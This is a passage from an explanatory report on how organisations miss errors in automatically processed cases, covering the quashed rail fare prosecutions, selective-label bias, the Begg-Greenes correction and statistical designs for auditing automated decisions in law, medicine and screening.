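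In August 2024 Paul Goldspring, the Chief Magistrate and most senior district judge in the magistrates' courts, ruled on six test cases in *Northern Trains Limited v Mark Ballington & Jade Wylie* (Goldspring, 2024). The companies accepted that a single magistrate had no power to try the offences, and Goldspring held that the proceedings were void, as if they had never happened. The same fault affected more than 74,000 cases. At a later two-minute hearing, he quashed 28,631 prosecutions by Northern and 41 by TransPennine Express, according to The Independent's *More than 28,000 rail fare evasion prosecutions quashed*. Northern had brought its cases in under four years, an average of about 20 a day.

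These were purely routing errors. Many of the passengers probably had travelled without a ticket, and the companies could lawfully have prosecuted them under the byelaws through the same fast-track procedure. Every charge named the Act, which the 2016 order did not include, so a lawyer could have found the mistake by comparing any one file with the order.

Goldspring records that the Department for Transport, not the courts, told the Ministry of Justice about the problem. A magistrate can take a case out of the procedure at any time before sentence, even after conviction, without a request from the defendant. That power did not stop these cases, presumably because each looked like an ordinary fare dispute and the magistrate assumed that the company was entitled to bring it. The defendants had little reason to check either, since the maximum fine was £500, and hardly anyone facing such a charge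 will look up which offences a ministerial order allows train companies to prosecute on paper.

### Reforms since the ruling

The Magistrates' Association (2024) responded to the ruling by renewing its call for reform, and its chief executive said the train companies had serious questions to answer. A few months earlier, the association had recommended that prosecutors read every plea and letter of mitigation before a magistrate decides the case. This would give a way out to ill defendants who reply but don't know they can ask the prosecutor to drop the charge, though not to those who never reply.

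The rail regulator also reviewed how companies enforce fares, as City, University of London's *Northern Trains Ltd v Ballington* notes. Its June 2025 report called for more consistency in deciding when to prosecute. The Ministry of Justice consulted in spring 2025 on tighter oversight of private prosecutors, including those that use the Single Justice Procedure. It makes sense that these proposals focus on the prosecutor's conduct, because the prosecutor chooses which track a case takes, much as the Home Secretary did in asylum appeals.

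Parliament has also provided for a faster procedure without a magistrate. Under a 2022 law, people charged with certain minor offences can plead guilty online and accept an automatic conviction with a fixed penalty. Defendants have to choose this procedure, so those who don't respond can't be convicted this way. But someone with a good defence or strong mitigation may choose it to get the matter over with, and no magistrate would read the file.

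### Who has to object

A second railway ruling shows how much depends on who has to raise the error. Passengers who receive a penalty fare can appeal, and a regulation limits the company's power to prosecute them if they do. When South Eastern Trains reviewed its old cases, it became worried that it had broken this rule. In February 2025, Goldspring held in *South Eastern Trains Limited -v- Nana Monteiro and also -v- Lejhae Levy* that the regulation barred prosecution only while the passenger's appeal was undecided, so most of the prosecutions were lawful.

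He also held that if a company did prosecute somebody during an appeal, the defendant would have to raise the point, the court had no duty to look for it, and a convicted person would have to appeal to the Crown Court. In the 2024 cases, the magistrate had no power to try the offence, so the court could cancel thousands of convictions without waiting for anyone to come forward. But a passenger with a good defence under the penalty fare rules benefits from it only if they know about it and act.

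| Exit route | Who has to act | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer from a fast-track asylum appeal | The applicant, who must persuade a judge | Judges transferred 6% of appeals |
| Charity appointment for torture survivors | The applicant's lawyer and the charity | More than 110 releases in six months of 2013 |
| Rule 35 medical report | A detention centre doctor, then a Home Office official | 9% of reports led to release (all detainees) |
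| Judicial review of an old asylum appeal | The applicant, who must show unfairness | TN's challenge failed; Temple Garden Chambers mention one that succeeded |
| Request for a full hearing in a minor criminal case | The defendant, in time | Available to all, but silence keeps the case in the fast lane |
| Magistrate's power to remove a case | The magistrate | Did not stop the 74,000 rail cases |
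| Quashing of a whole class of convictions | A government department and the Chief Magistrate | 28,672 prosecutions quashed in one hearing |

Routes out of the fast track that require an objection work best for people who understand the procedure, can get advice and are well enough to act. A hard case is often hard because the person can't do these things. An asylum seeker who is too frightened to mention torture and a defendant with dementia who doesn't open the letter are likely to stay on the fast track, and their silence looks the same as that of someone with no case. The number of objections is therefore a poor estimate of the number of routing errors.

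Removing the need to object isn't enough. In theory, neither the doctor's report nor the magistrate's power depended on an objection, but both left many wrongly sorted cases in the fast track. The doctor could raise a concern but not release anyone, and the official who could release the detainee was free to find the report unconvincing. Magistrates could act but had no particular reason to suspect a problem. The charity appointments and the mass quashing were more effective because a definite fact (a booked appointment, or an offence missing from the order) settled the matter without any judgment about the individual. Few hard cases have such a fact, and somebody still has to look for it. Northern's unlawful prosecutions went on for nearly four years before the Transport department's warning led to a ruling.

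## Why errors in the automated lane leave so little trace

Most routing errors are harder to find than the train companies' mistake, which was visible in every charge. An organisation can learn that a case was hard only if someone examines it in full, and this happens mainly with the cases it sends to staff. It therefore knows least about the cases that were settled automatically.

### Selective labels

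In machine learning, a *label* is the true answer for a case, such as whether a patient had cancer. Labels are *selective* when an earlier decision determines which cases get one. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases them. If the judge detains somebody who would have returned, no later event can reveal the mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues had the same problem in 2018 when they compared judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's.

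Child protection hotlines are closer to an automated lane. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes how the outcome is known only for calls that staff chose to take further. If staff wrongly screen out a call about a child, that child may never appear in the data.

A decision based on a prediction can itself cause the predicted outcome. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a patient they don't expect to recover. The patient dies, and nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered with continued treatment. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) examines programs meant to support this judgment, which have to be trained on records affected by doctors' earlier decisions to withdraw life support.

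Measuring accuracy from such incomplete records leads to verification bias, which has been common in medicine. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites two reviews of published studies. One found that 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 had the bias without their authors recognising it, and the other found the bias in 54% of 112 studies.

### The Begg-Greenes correction

In the earlier example of the agency with 10,000 cases, staff examine all 2,000 deferred cases and find 400 hard ones. The agency doesn't know that the automated lane holds another 100 hard cases, so it has people examine a random sample of 80 automated cases in full, and they find one hard case.

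| | Human lane | Automated lane |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Examined in full | 2,000 | 80 |
| Found to be hard | 400 | 1 |
| Estimated hard cases in the lane | 400 | 100 |

The agency now knows of 401 hard cases, and its rule sent 400 of them to staff. The agency examined every case sent to staff but only one in 100 of the automated ones, so the single miss represents about 100. The rule therefore caught 400 of an estimated 500 hard cases, or 80%. Counting only the known cases would put the figure at 99.8%.

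Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the general form of this correction in 1983. Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, derives it from Bayes' rule. In the agency's terms, the share of hard cases caught is

P(hard | deferred) · P(deferred) / [P(hard | deferred) · P(deferred) + P(hard | automated) · P(automated)]

which gives (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.0125 × 0.8) = 0.04 / 0.05 = 80%. The agency knows from its own log how many cases went each way, and it estimates the other two probabilities from the cases that people examined.

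The formula assumes that, among cases with the same routing result, hard cases are as likely to be checked as easy ones. Drawing the 80 cases by lottery makes this true. If people chose the cases in some other way, the agency couldn't test the assumption with its own data because the information that would disprove it is missing, as de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues point out in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*.

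One hard case in 80 gives a lane error rate of 1.25%, which is an unbiased estimate for the whole lane and needs no correction. An agency can publish an unbiased lane error rate and still badly overstate the share of hard cases it catches.

The correction can make a large difference. In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, the correction lowered the measured sensitivity of a needle test for breast cancer from 97% to 86%.

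### An estimate that rests on one case

The agency's 80% is exactly right, but only by luck. The next table shows what an audit of 80 cases could have found, given that the automated lane held 100 hard cases.

| Hard cases found among the 80 | Chance of this result | Estimated share caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 100% |
| 1 | 37% | 80% |
| 2 | 19% | 67% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 57% or less |

More than a third of the time, the agency would have found nothing and concluded that its rule was perfect. Finding one hard case in 80 is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with anything from about 3 to about 540 hard cases in the lane, so the rule may have caught anywhere from 42% to 99% of all hard cases.

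Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found the same weakness in medical research. One study they re-examined had tested 435 women for a virus that causes cervical cancer and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Only 122 had the definitive examination, which found no disease in any woman who had tested negative. One such miss would have cut the figure to 70%. The estimate from a heart scan study of 14,273 patients was much more stable because the study had found 32 misses. Its sensitivity would have been 68% with 25 misses and 62% with 40. The precision of the estimate depends mostly on how many misses the checks find, and a good routing rule makes misses rare.

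### When staff choose what to check

Most organisations don't check by lottery. Staff look again at the cases that worry them, which breaks the assumption behind the correction.

Alonzo describes a study of 487 people who came to an emergency department with chest pain and had an ultrasound of the heart under stress. Doctors sent 62.5% of those who tested positive for an angiogram, the definitive test for blocked arteries, but only 6.9% of those who tested negative. Among the patients who had an angiogram, the ultrasound had detected 74.1% of the cases of disease. Correcting for the difference in referral rates lowers this figure to 24.0%.

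The corrected sensitivity is probably too low. Only 28 patients with a negative ultrasound had an angiogram, and 15 of them had the disease. The formula assumes that the disease was as common among the 379 whom doctors didn't send for an angiogram, but doctors presumably chose the 28 because something else about them was alarming. If we assume nothing about the unchecked patients, the sensitivity could be anywhere from 10% to 83%.

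A later version of the correction, by Xiao-Hua Zhou, allows for such choices. To use it, researchers must know how many times more likely doctors were to check a sick patient than a healthy one with the same test result. Alonzo notes that they rarely know this.

### Retraining on the cases people saw

To update its program, an organisation needs recent cases with known answers, and most of those come from the human lane. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, use the example of fraud analysts who review about 5% of purchases, picked because they are difficult for the program to classify. The other 95% have no human answer and differ in kind from the purchases the analysts review, so developers can't use the standard training method to update a deferral system that is already running.

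If they retrain on the reviewed cases anyway, the program can get worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* with an example, retold here as a story about a lender. Nine in ten applicants are of type A, one in ten is of type B, and all of them would repay. The lender's model is crude, so the more it favours type B, the more it marks down type A. If it were trained on everybody's repayment records, it would learn to favour neither. But it starts with a slight preference for type B, so the lender lends only to them, and they all repay. Retraining on those loans pushes the preference as far as the model allows. Type A applicants never get loans, so the lender never collects the repayment records that would correct the model.

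Deferral can produce the same loop. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, studied a system in which a language model answers questions and passes some to experts. The system gets feedback on whether the model's answer was right only if it defers the question. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time on some type of question but gets the first five right, which happens about one time in six. A system that treats this record as the model's true accuracy will stop deferring such questions, so it will get no feedback on the model's later mistakes.

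Saketos and colleagues' remedy is to use a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until enough evidence has built up. After five right answers out of five, for example, a standard 95% lower limit is only about 55%, so the system would keep deferring to experts. In a test on 100,000 medical exam questions, this system's extra loss compared with an ideal rule was about 100, versus about 2,240 for a system that used its best current estimate. The method assumes that experts are always right and that the model's accuracy at each level of confidence stays the same. If the model gets worse at a type of question after the system has stopped deferring it, the system won't detect the decline.

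Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, suggest sending some social media posts to human reviewers mainly to get the reviewers' labels. To avoid overloading the reviewers, their method keeps at most one such post in the queue at a time.

Training a program on checked cases can even make it rank people backwards. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three programs on electrocardiograms from emergency patients who had gone on to an invasive test of their heart arteries. The programs predicted which of these patients would then have a stent or bypass. Among tested patients, they scored 0.740 to 0.770 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers used the programs to rank untested patients by their risk of a serious cardiac event within 30 days, the scores fell to between 0.381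 and 0.478, which is worse than chance.

The likely reason is how doctors choose whom to test. When an electrocardiogram looks normal, they order the invasive test only if something else worries them, such as the patient's symptoms or a blood result. Many tested patients with normal-looking recordings are therefore ill, and a program that sees only the recordings can learn to treat a normal recording as a sign of illness. Programs trained on types of heart attack that usually show up on the recording scored 0.680 to 0.709 among untested patients.

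The comparison is imperfect because the researchers had to use a different outcome for untested patients, and people have cardiac events for other reasons. But random guessing would score 0.5 on either outcome, and all three programs scored lower. A hospital would therefore have done better choosing at random which untested patients a doctor should see than using any of these programs to choose them.

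### Harm that appears late or elsewhere

An organisation can also wait to see who comes to harm, but this is a weaker check than a full examination. De Groot and colleagues give the example of a test for broken elbows, in which patients who couldn't straighten the arm had an X-ray. Those who could were meant to get a phone call 7 to 10 days later, and to return for an X-ray only if their answers raised concern. The original study treated the two checks as equivalent. But 181 patients who could straighten the arm had been X-rayed anyway. When de Groot's team used these patients to correct the results, the share of cleared patients who had no fracture fell below the 97% that doctors wanted.

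Staff may have X-rayed those 181 because they looked worse than the others, which would exaggerate the problem. Some of the extra fractures may also have healed without trouble, and for those patients the phone call was arguably the better check.

In other cases the harm is serious but the organisation doesn't hear of it in time, or at all. An interval cancer can take two years to appear, a patient whom DERM wrongly discharged may have the melanoma removed at another hospital, and Britain's visa service rarely hears about overstayers. If a program were retrained every few months and decisions with no reported harm were counted as correct, it would learn from all of these errors as examples of good decisions.

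### Complaints, appeals and overrides

Complaints lead to checks, but the people affected choose which cases get checked by deciding whether to complain. Complaint counts can therefore be a misleading measure of error, though they are tempting to use because complaints are easy to count.

Suppose two organisations each have 100 hard cases among 8,000 automated ones. One is a shop that automates refunds, whose customers know what they are owed, and 60 of the 100 complain. The other is a clinic that discharges patients who can't tell that anything was missed, and 2 of the 100 come back. The clinic's rate of justified complaints is one-thirtieth of the shop's, although it made just as many errors and they were more dangerous.

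The Begg-Greenes correction doesn't help with complaints. If 40 of the shop's correctly sorted customers also complain, 60 of its 100 complaints are justified. Treating those 100 complaints as a random sample would give an estimate of 4,800 hard cases in the lane. Zhou's version would give the right answer if the shop knew that a misrouted customer was about 120 times as likely to complain as anyone else, but the shop could learn that ratio only by finding the misrouted customers who didn't complain.

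Some people, like many Canadian visa applicants, don't complain because they don't know how their case was sorted. Others don't complain because they benefit from the error, like an ineligible visitor whom Canada's model approves. Complaints about the Canadian system will therefore mostly concern delays and refusals, even though the model's direct mistakes are wrong approvals.

An appeal may also fail to correct an error, because whoever hears it may lack the same evidence that was missing the first time. This problem arose in the British asylum fast track.

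An override requires somebody to look at the case, so a fully automated lane has no overrides. Where staff do look, the number of overrides depends partly on their instructions and targets, so a low number doesn't show that errors are rare. A high number doesn't show that errors are common either. When second readers overturned DERM's decisions to discharge patients, very few of those patients can have had cancer.

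In some settings, a low complaint rate is good evidence that errors are rare. If a bank's fraud program wrongly blocks a card, the customer finds out at the till, wants to fix the problem and can usually do so with a phone call. When few customers call, the bank can be fairly confident that it blocks few genuine payments. The complaint rate is reliable here because the people affected notice the error quickly, are harmed by it, can object easily and can reach somebody who can establish the facts.

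Where these conditions don't hold, a random audit can show how many errors complaints miss. If the estimate from the audit is about 100 misrouted cases and complaints uncovered 5 of them, complaints reveal about one in 20. The agency can then use complaints to track changes in the number of errors between audits, as long as people's willingness to complain stays the same. A justified complaint is worth investigating even when the total is low, because a program that misrouted one person has probably misrouted others like them.

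### Assumptions in place of answers

Without an audit, anywhere from none to all of the agency's 8,000 automated cases could be hard, so its rule may have caught anywhere from 5% to 100% of hard cases. Even if the agency assumes that the rule sorts no worse than a lottery, the lower limit rises only to 20%. The agency needs a stronger assumption to narrow the range further.

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) reviews a family of methods that give extra weight to checked cases of a kind people seldom check, or predict the missing answers from similar cases. These methods assume that whoever chose which cases to check relied only on recorded information. When the decision-maker knew more than the record shows, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can generally give only a range of possible results.

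The methods also work only if every kind of case has some chance of being checked. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that this is rarely true, because people never check the cases they find very easy. A program with a fixed cut-off never sends a case on the automated side to a person, so there are no checked cases there to weight.

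Lakkaraju and colleagues work around some of the missing outcomes by using differences between judges. If defendants reach judges more or less at random, a lenient judge's releases show what happens to people whom a strict judge would have detained. An agency could make a similar comparison if its offices had comparable cases but used different cut-offs. It can't do so when every office uses the same program with the same settings.

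Experts can sometimes supply the answers. De-Arteaga and colleagues treat a decision as correct when almost all experts would make it, and in the cardiac arrest study, experts judge what would have happened if treatment had continued. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, also treat consistent past decisions as correct. This is reasonable where experts have good grounds for agreeing, but it counts any mistake they share as correct.

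Other researchers accept that people used unrecorded information and put a limit on how much it mattered. Gao and Yin (2023) give a toy example in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*. In medical terms, doctors choose which patients to treat, using unrecorded information about who will benefit. Patients gain 1.2 units on average under the doctors' decisions, and would gain 1.0 if a program treated everybody. But an estimate from the records would put the program's average gain at 1.6, because most of the patients the doctors treated were those who would benefit. A method that ignored the unrecorded information would therefore assign these cases to the program.

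Gao and Yin instead assume that the hidden information changed the odds of treatment by at most a factor called Γ (gamma). With Γ set to 4, the program's true result could be as low as 1.0, so their method leaves the cases with the doctors. With Γ set to 1, which means the hidden information didn't change the odds at all, the method would choose the program. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), which uses the same kind of limit, says that in practice policymakers set the limit from their prior beliefs. An agency that wants to automate more cases therefore has a motive to believe that Γ is small.

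Valdrighi and colleagues also train their model for the worst case. They assume a range for the probability that each kind of rejected applicant would have repaid, and use the least favourable value in it. The gap between their model and one trained on full records has a known limit, but that limit grows with wider ranges and more unlabelled cases.

Schubert and colleagues tried weighting in a simulation of their electrocardiogram problem. With weights based only on the data available to the program, it still ranked untested patients backwards, but weights based on each patient's true chance of being tested prevented this. A hospital can't normally know those chances, because they depend on what doctors noticed at the bedside, but an agency that picks cases for review by lottery knows them exactly.

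## How to audit the automated lane

The simplest audit is to have people fully review a random sample of cases from the automated lane. But routing errors are rare, so a small sample, like the 80 cases in the earlier example, can easily contain none.

That agency automated 8,000 cases, of which 100 were hard, so the lane's error rate was 1.25%. Each file it draws has a 98.75% chance of being easy, so a sample of 100 files contains no hard cases about 28% of the time (0.9875^100 ≈ 0.28). With 300 files, that chance falls to about 2%.

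An agency that finds no hard cases in 300 files from its automated lane still can't conclude that the lane has none. The true rate could be close to 1%, or about 80 of the lane's 8,000 cases. Staff found 400 hard cases in the human lane, so 80 more in the automated lane would mean that the routing rule misses one hard case in six.

### The rule of three

The 1% comes from a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three. If a fraction p of the lane is misrouted, the chance that n randomly drawn cases include no routing error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

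(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

| Files examined, no errors found | Upper limit for the lane error rate | Hard cases the lane could still hold | Missed share this would imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 240 | 38% |
| 300 | 1% | 80 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 24 | 6% |

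To claim that its rule misses fewer than 5% of hard cases, the agency would need to check about 1,140 files, a seventh of the lane, and find no errors. It would fail this test, because a sample of that size would include about 14 of the lane's 100 hard cases.

If an audit finds 25 errors, the margin of error is roughly 40% of the estimated error rate in either direction. At an error rate of 1.25%, the agency would have to examine about 2,000 files to find that many. It can pool monthly samples over a year as long as the routing rule and the mix of cases stay the same, but it has to start the count again after a software update.

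### Sampling more heavily where errors are likely

An agency that has some idea where its errors are wastes effort if it draws every file with the same probability. Suppose 800 of the automated cases scored close to the cut-off, and 64 of those are hard, compared with 36 of the other 7,200. The agency can examine 400 files and takes 200 from each group.

| | Near the cut-off | All other automated cases |
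|---|---|---|
| Cases | 800 | 7,200 |
| Examined | 200 | 200 |
| Chance of selection | 1 in 4 | 1 in 36 |
| Found to be hard | 16 | 1 |
| Cases each find stands for | 4 | 36 |
| Estimated hard cases | 64 | 36 |

The auditor weights each hard case found by the inverse of its chance of selection, which gives an estimated total of 100 in the automated lane. Without these weights, the auditor would estimate 340 from the 17 hard cases in 400 files.

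A plain random sample of 400 would have found about five hard cases, so the weighted design gives staff three times as many mistakes to learn from. It improves the estimate of the total much less, reducing the typical error only from about 43 cases to about 38. Most of the uncertainty comes from the single hard case found among the 7,200. The estimate would have been 64 if the reviewers had missed that case, and 136 if they had found a second one.

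Every case in the lane needs some chance of being selected for the audit, however small, including the files that everyone considers safe. If the agency exempts 2,000 such files and they contain 30 of the lane's 100 hard cases, no sample of the remaining 6,000 can reveal more than 70. A mistaken belief about what makes a case easy would also do the most damage among the exempted files.

An agency that wants the 1% limit for each of six groups of people needs 300 error-free files from each group, or 1,800 in all. If a group makes up only 2% of the lane, an ordinary random sample of 300 will include about six of its members, and even if the audit finds no errors among those six, the group's error rate could still be almost 40%. The agency would do better to examine all 160 of that group's cases, much as NICE's committee wanted a professional to review every DERM result for patients with black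 or brown skin. Comparing two groups takes even larger samples. The agency would need about 2,300 files from each to have an 80% chance of detecting that one group's error rate is 2% and the other's is 1%.

### What makes a second look valid

These calculations assume that the reviewers are right, and often they aren't. In lawsuits, lawyers check samples of documents that software has set aside as irrelevant. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of legal document specialists, lists reviewer bias as one of the things that can distort these checks, since the reviewers know that every document was first judged irrelevant. Hiding the label isn't enough if all the files come from the automated lane, because reviewers can work out how they were sorted. Mixing the audit files into ordinary work is better, because then an officer rechecking one of Canada's automatic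 visa approvals, for example, can't tell it from any other application.

A Polish audit of cervical smears shows how much can go wrong even with a careful design. *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* (Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski, 2023) linked about three million smears from 2010 to 2013 to the national cancer registry. The researchers found 613 smears that laboratories had reported as normal although the woman was diagnosed with cervical cancer within 42 months. They mixed the slides they could get with randomly chosen ones from the same laboratories and gave them all to three pathologists, each with over 30 years of experience. The pathologists knew the purpose of the study but not which slides came from women with cancer. They worked independently, and a verdict required at least two of them to agree.

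| Verdict of at least two pathologists | 374 slides from women later diagnosed | 830 comparison slides first reported as normal |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 54.6% | 23.9% |
| Normal | 24.3% | 55.9% |
| Unsatisfactory for evaluation | 12.6% | 13.9% |
| No majority | 8.6% | 6.4% |

Without the comparison slides, the audit would have appeared to show that laboratories misread more than half of the slides from women who went on to have cancer. But the expert pathologists also called nearly a quarter of the comparison slides abnormal, although the programme's laboratories reported only 2.6% of smears as abnormal. Some of these comparison slides may have been real misses. More probably, the pathologists lowered their threshold because they expected an audit to contain many errors, an explanation that Macios and colleagues consider. The pathologists also agreed poorly with each other, scoring 0.27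 on the cancer slides and 0.14 on the comparison slides, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The programme chose its next auditors by testing them on a standard set of slides.

False alarms can be rarer than this. In a smaller review, *Poor Cervical Cancer Screening Attendance and False Negatives*, the reviewers confirmed all 122 comparison smears as negative and reclassified 27.1% of the smears from women with cancer as positive.

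False alarms matter more when hard cases are rare. If a reviewer wrongly calls 2% of easy cases hard, a sample of 1,000 from the agency's lane will produce about 20 false alarms alongside 12 or 13 real hard cases, and the lane will appear to contain about two and a half times as many hard cases as it does. A second reviewer should therefore check every case the first one flags, without seeing the first verdict, and a third should settle any disagreement.

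Adding more readers for flagged cases doesn't help with the hard cases that the first reviewer passes. Gill (2012), a cytology consultant, told an American advisory committee in *Automated Cytology Workload* that screening appears better when rescreening is worse. If the first reading of 100 abnormal slides catches 90 and the second catches half of the remaining 10, the laboratory will know of 95 and calculate that the first reading missed about 5%. It will get nearly the same figure if the first reading catches only 70 and the second catches an eighth of the rest. Gill cites a laboratory that rescreened 200,000 smears in three months and found no errors by 33 of its 65 screeners. If the smears were spread evenly, each screener had about 3,000, and even an error rate of 0.5% would have meant about 15 mistakes per person.

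An organisation can measure how many hard cases its reviewers catch by planting cases whose answers it already knows. At least two laboratories in Wales did this around 1999 by slipping known positive slides into the pile for review, according to *Technological advances* (Castanon, 2020). If reviewers catch 30 of 40 planted cases, they are finding about 75% of the hard cases, so if they find 18 real ones in an audit of 2,000 files, there are probably about 24 in total. The planted cases should be as difficult as real misses, so earlier misses that were discovered some other way are better than cases the routing rule caught, which are likely to be too easy.

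Planted cases need to be scattered through the real pile, because people search differently when targets are common. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* cites an experiment in which participants missed 7% of targets that appeared half the time, 16% of those that appeared a tenth of the time, and 30% of those that appeared in 1% of cases. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* reports the same pattern with mammograms. A reviewer who does well on a training set half full of cancers may therefore do much worse on an automated lane. (The opposite pattern among the people who classified galaxies, described earlier, is another reason to measure reviewers on the actual pile.)

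Reviewers also need information that the machine didn't have. A pathologist who re-examines a slide can find abnormal cells that someone overlooked, but not disease that the doctor missed by sampling the wrong spot. To count those cases, a screening programme would have to examine some of the women it screened again.

### Four practices compared

Organisations that can't afford the ideal audit have developed cheaper substitutes, and each leaves a different kind of error out of view.

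| Practice | What it detects | What it misses | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescreening normal smears | Slides that the first reader misread | Disease that isn't on the slide, and most misread slides outside the sample | Short, because it comes before the result goes out | At least one extra reading for every ten normal slides |
| Elusion test | Relevant documents among those the software discarded | Documents removed before the software ran, and any that reviewers also misjudge | Short, if lawyers do it before handing documents over | Reviewers' time on the sample |
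| Linkage to later outcomes | Serious harm, wherever it occurs, if a register records it | Errors that cause no recorded harm | Months or years | Low per case once records are linked, plus expert review |
| Comparison around the cut-off | Whether people or the program do better on borderline cases | Confident mistakes far from the cut-off | As long as it takes to learn the right answers | Little, if those answers already exist |

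### Rescreening smears

American federal rules require laboratories to re-examine at least 10% of the smears their technicians read as normal. The sample must include both randomly chosen slides and slides from women at higher risk, and laboratories must finish the review before reporting the result.

The CDC's *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories*, a 1997 report from America's public health agency, shows how to calculate the share of abnormal slides a laboratory misses. If a laboratory reads 1,000 slides and calls 20 abnormal, and a second reading of the other 980 finds five more, it has missed 5 of 25 abnormal slides, or 20%. The CDC suggests investigating when the rate is above 20%. The lane's error rate is only 0.5%, because it counts the same five slides against all 980.

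That difference makes one of the report's examples hard to interpret. In 1993, inspectors found serious deficiencies at a hospital laboratory in Rhode Island, and the hospital had almost 30,000 slides reread. The laboratory had been correct in 99.4% of cases. The CDC mentions this to show that rescreening everything is rarely productive. But the laboratory in the CDC's worked example was correct on 99.5% of slides while missing one in five abnormalities, so the 99.4% figure doesn't show that the Rhode Island laboratory was safe.

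The size of the laboratory also affects how much rescreening can reveal. A laboratory with 49,000 normal slides a year and the same error rate would rescreen 4,900 of them and find about 25 mistakes, enough for a rough estimate. About 225 other women would still get a false all-clear. In the 1990s, outside inspectors used much smaller samples, of at least 0.1% of a laboratory's annual volume and no fewer than 100 slides. Even if all 100 were normal slides from a laboratory that missed one abnormality in five, the inspectors would have found no missed abnormality about 60% of the time.

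A laboratory can estimate its miss rate from random and high-risk slides together if it keeps the two groups separate, knows what fraction of each it examined, and applies the weights described above. The CDC says that only random rescreening can give this rate, because a review focused on high-risk women finds more errors per slide, but that is right when nobody records how the slides were chosen. How thoroughly rescreeners should search depends on the purpose of the audit. To count the hard cases in a lane, they should search as thoroughly as they can. The CDC tells them to work at normal thoroughness because an exhaustive search wouldn't reflect ordinary practice, which suits a comparison between laboratories.

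Staff at British laboratories took a second look, of about 60 seconds, at every slide first read as normal or inadequate. Castanon reports that experts recommended this over fully rereading 10% of the slides because it was as good at preventing missed abnormalities. Gill harshly criticizes rapid review of any sort and doubts that it measurably improves screening. Briefly checking all the slides may well catch more abnormalities than carefully rereading a tenth of them, but it gives a poor estimate of the miss rate unless someone also plants slides known to be abnormal.

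In October 2012 Wales adopted the FocalPoint software used in the MAVARIC trial, including the option of leaving some slides unread. Staff had to check only about 20% of the slides that the software classified as negative. At the rate found in the trial, 10,000 cleared slides would include about 20 from women with precancerous disease or worse, and a random 20% check would cover about four of them.

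### Sampling the discard pile

In a large American lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of emails and hand over the relevant ones. Software ranks the documents, lawyers read those near the top, and nobody reads the rest. An *elusion test* estimates how many of the unread documents are relevant by checking a random sample of them. According to ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, the test is supplementing or even replacing older methods, partly because it is easier to run when relevant documents are rare.

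An elusion rate, the share of discarded documents that are relevant, is a lane error rate, so it makes the search look better than it is when relevant documents are rare. If a company hands over 20,000 relevant documents and discards 900,000 others, an elusion rate of 1% means the search missed 9,000 relevant documents, or 31% of all the relevant ones. The other side should also ask what share of the relevant documents the search missed.

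An audit is also weaker when the reviewer has a reason to miss errors. In *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, a 2023 patent dispute, the parties fought over whether the plaintiff had produced all its relevant emails. According to the law firm Sidley, an agreed order required the plaintiff to redo some of its production and carry out elusion testing. In such a test, the party that discarded the documents reviews a sample of them, and any relevant document it finds may help its opponent. A government department that audits its own automated approvals has a similar conflict of interest.

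Unlike most audits, the test catches errors while they are still easy to fix. If the sample contains too many relevant emails, the lawyers can lower the software's cut-off and search again. A clinic that discovers the same problem among discharged patients first has to track those patients down.

### Following people afterwards

Linking decisions to later events can reveal mistakes that the organisation would otherwise miss. The Polish registry, for example, identified women with cancer whichever hospital had diagnosed them. Reviewing the earlier decisions in such cases is also an efficient way to find errors to study. The CDC lists reviews of earlier normal smears from women who were later diagnosed, in which readers changed between 7.5% and 70.7% of the results, depending partly on whether they counted unsatisfactory slides. By comparison, readers changed 0.28% of the results in a review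 of 3,962 slides, some random and some from high-risk patients.

A bad outcome doesn't prove that the earlier decision was wrong, though. The Polish pathologists judged 24.3% of the slides from women with cancer to be normal, so for those women the earlier reading was correct and any failure lay elsewhere. The audit also took place between 2018 and 2021, five to eleven years after the smears, and by then some laboratories had lawfully destroyed their slides. One laboratory refused to hand over its slides because it doubted that the request was legal. An audit based on a cancer registry also misses women whose precancerous changes went unnoticed and later healed.

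In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) applied the method to patients whom emergency doctors had not tested for a heart attack. They trained a program on tested patients, used it to predict the risk of untested ones, and then checked what happened to the untested patients it rated as high-risk. Many went on to have serious heart problems or die. Doctors also tested many patients whose predicted risk was low and who gained nothing from the test.

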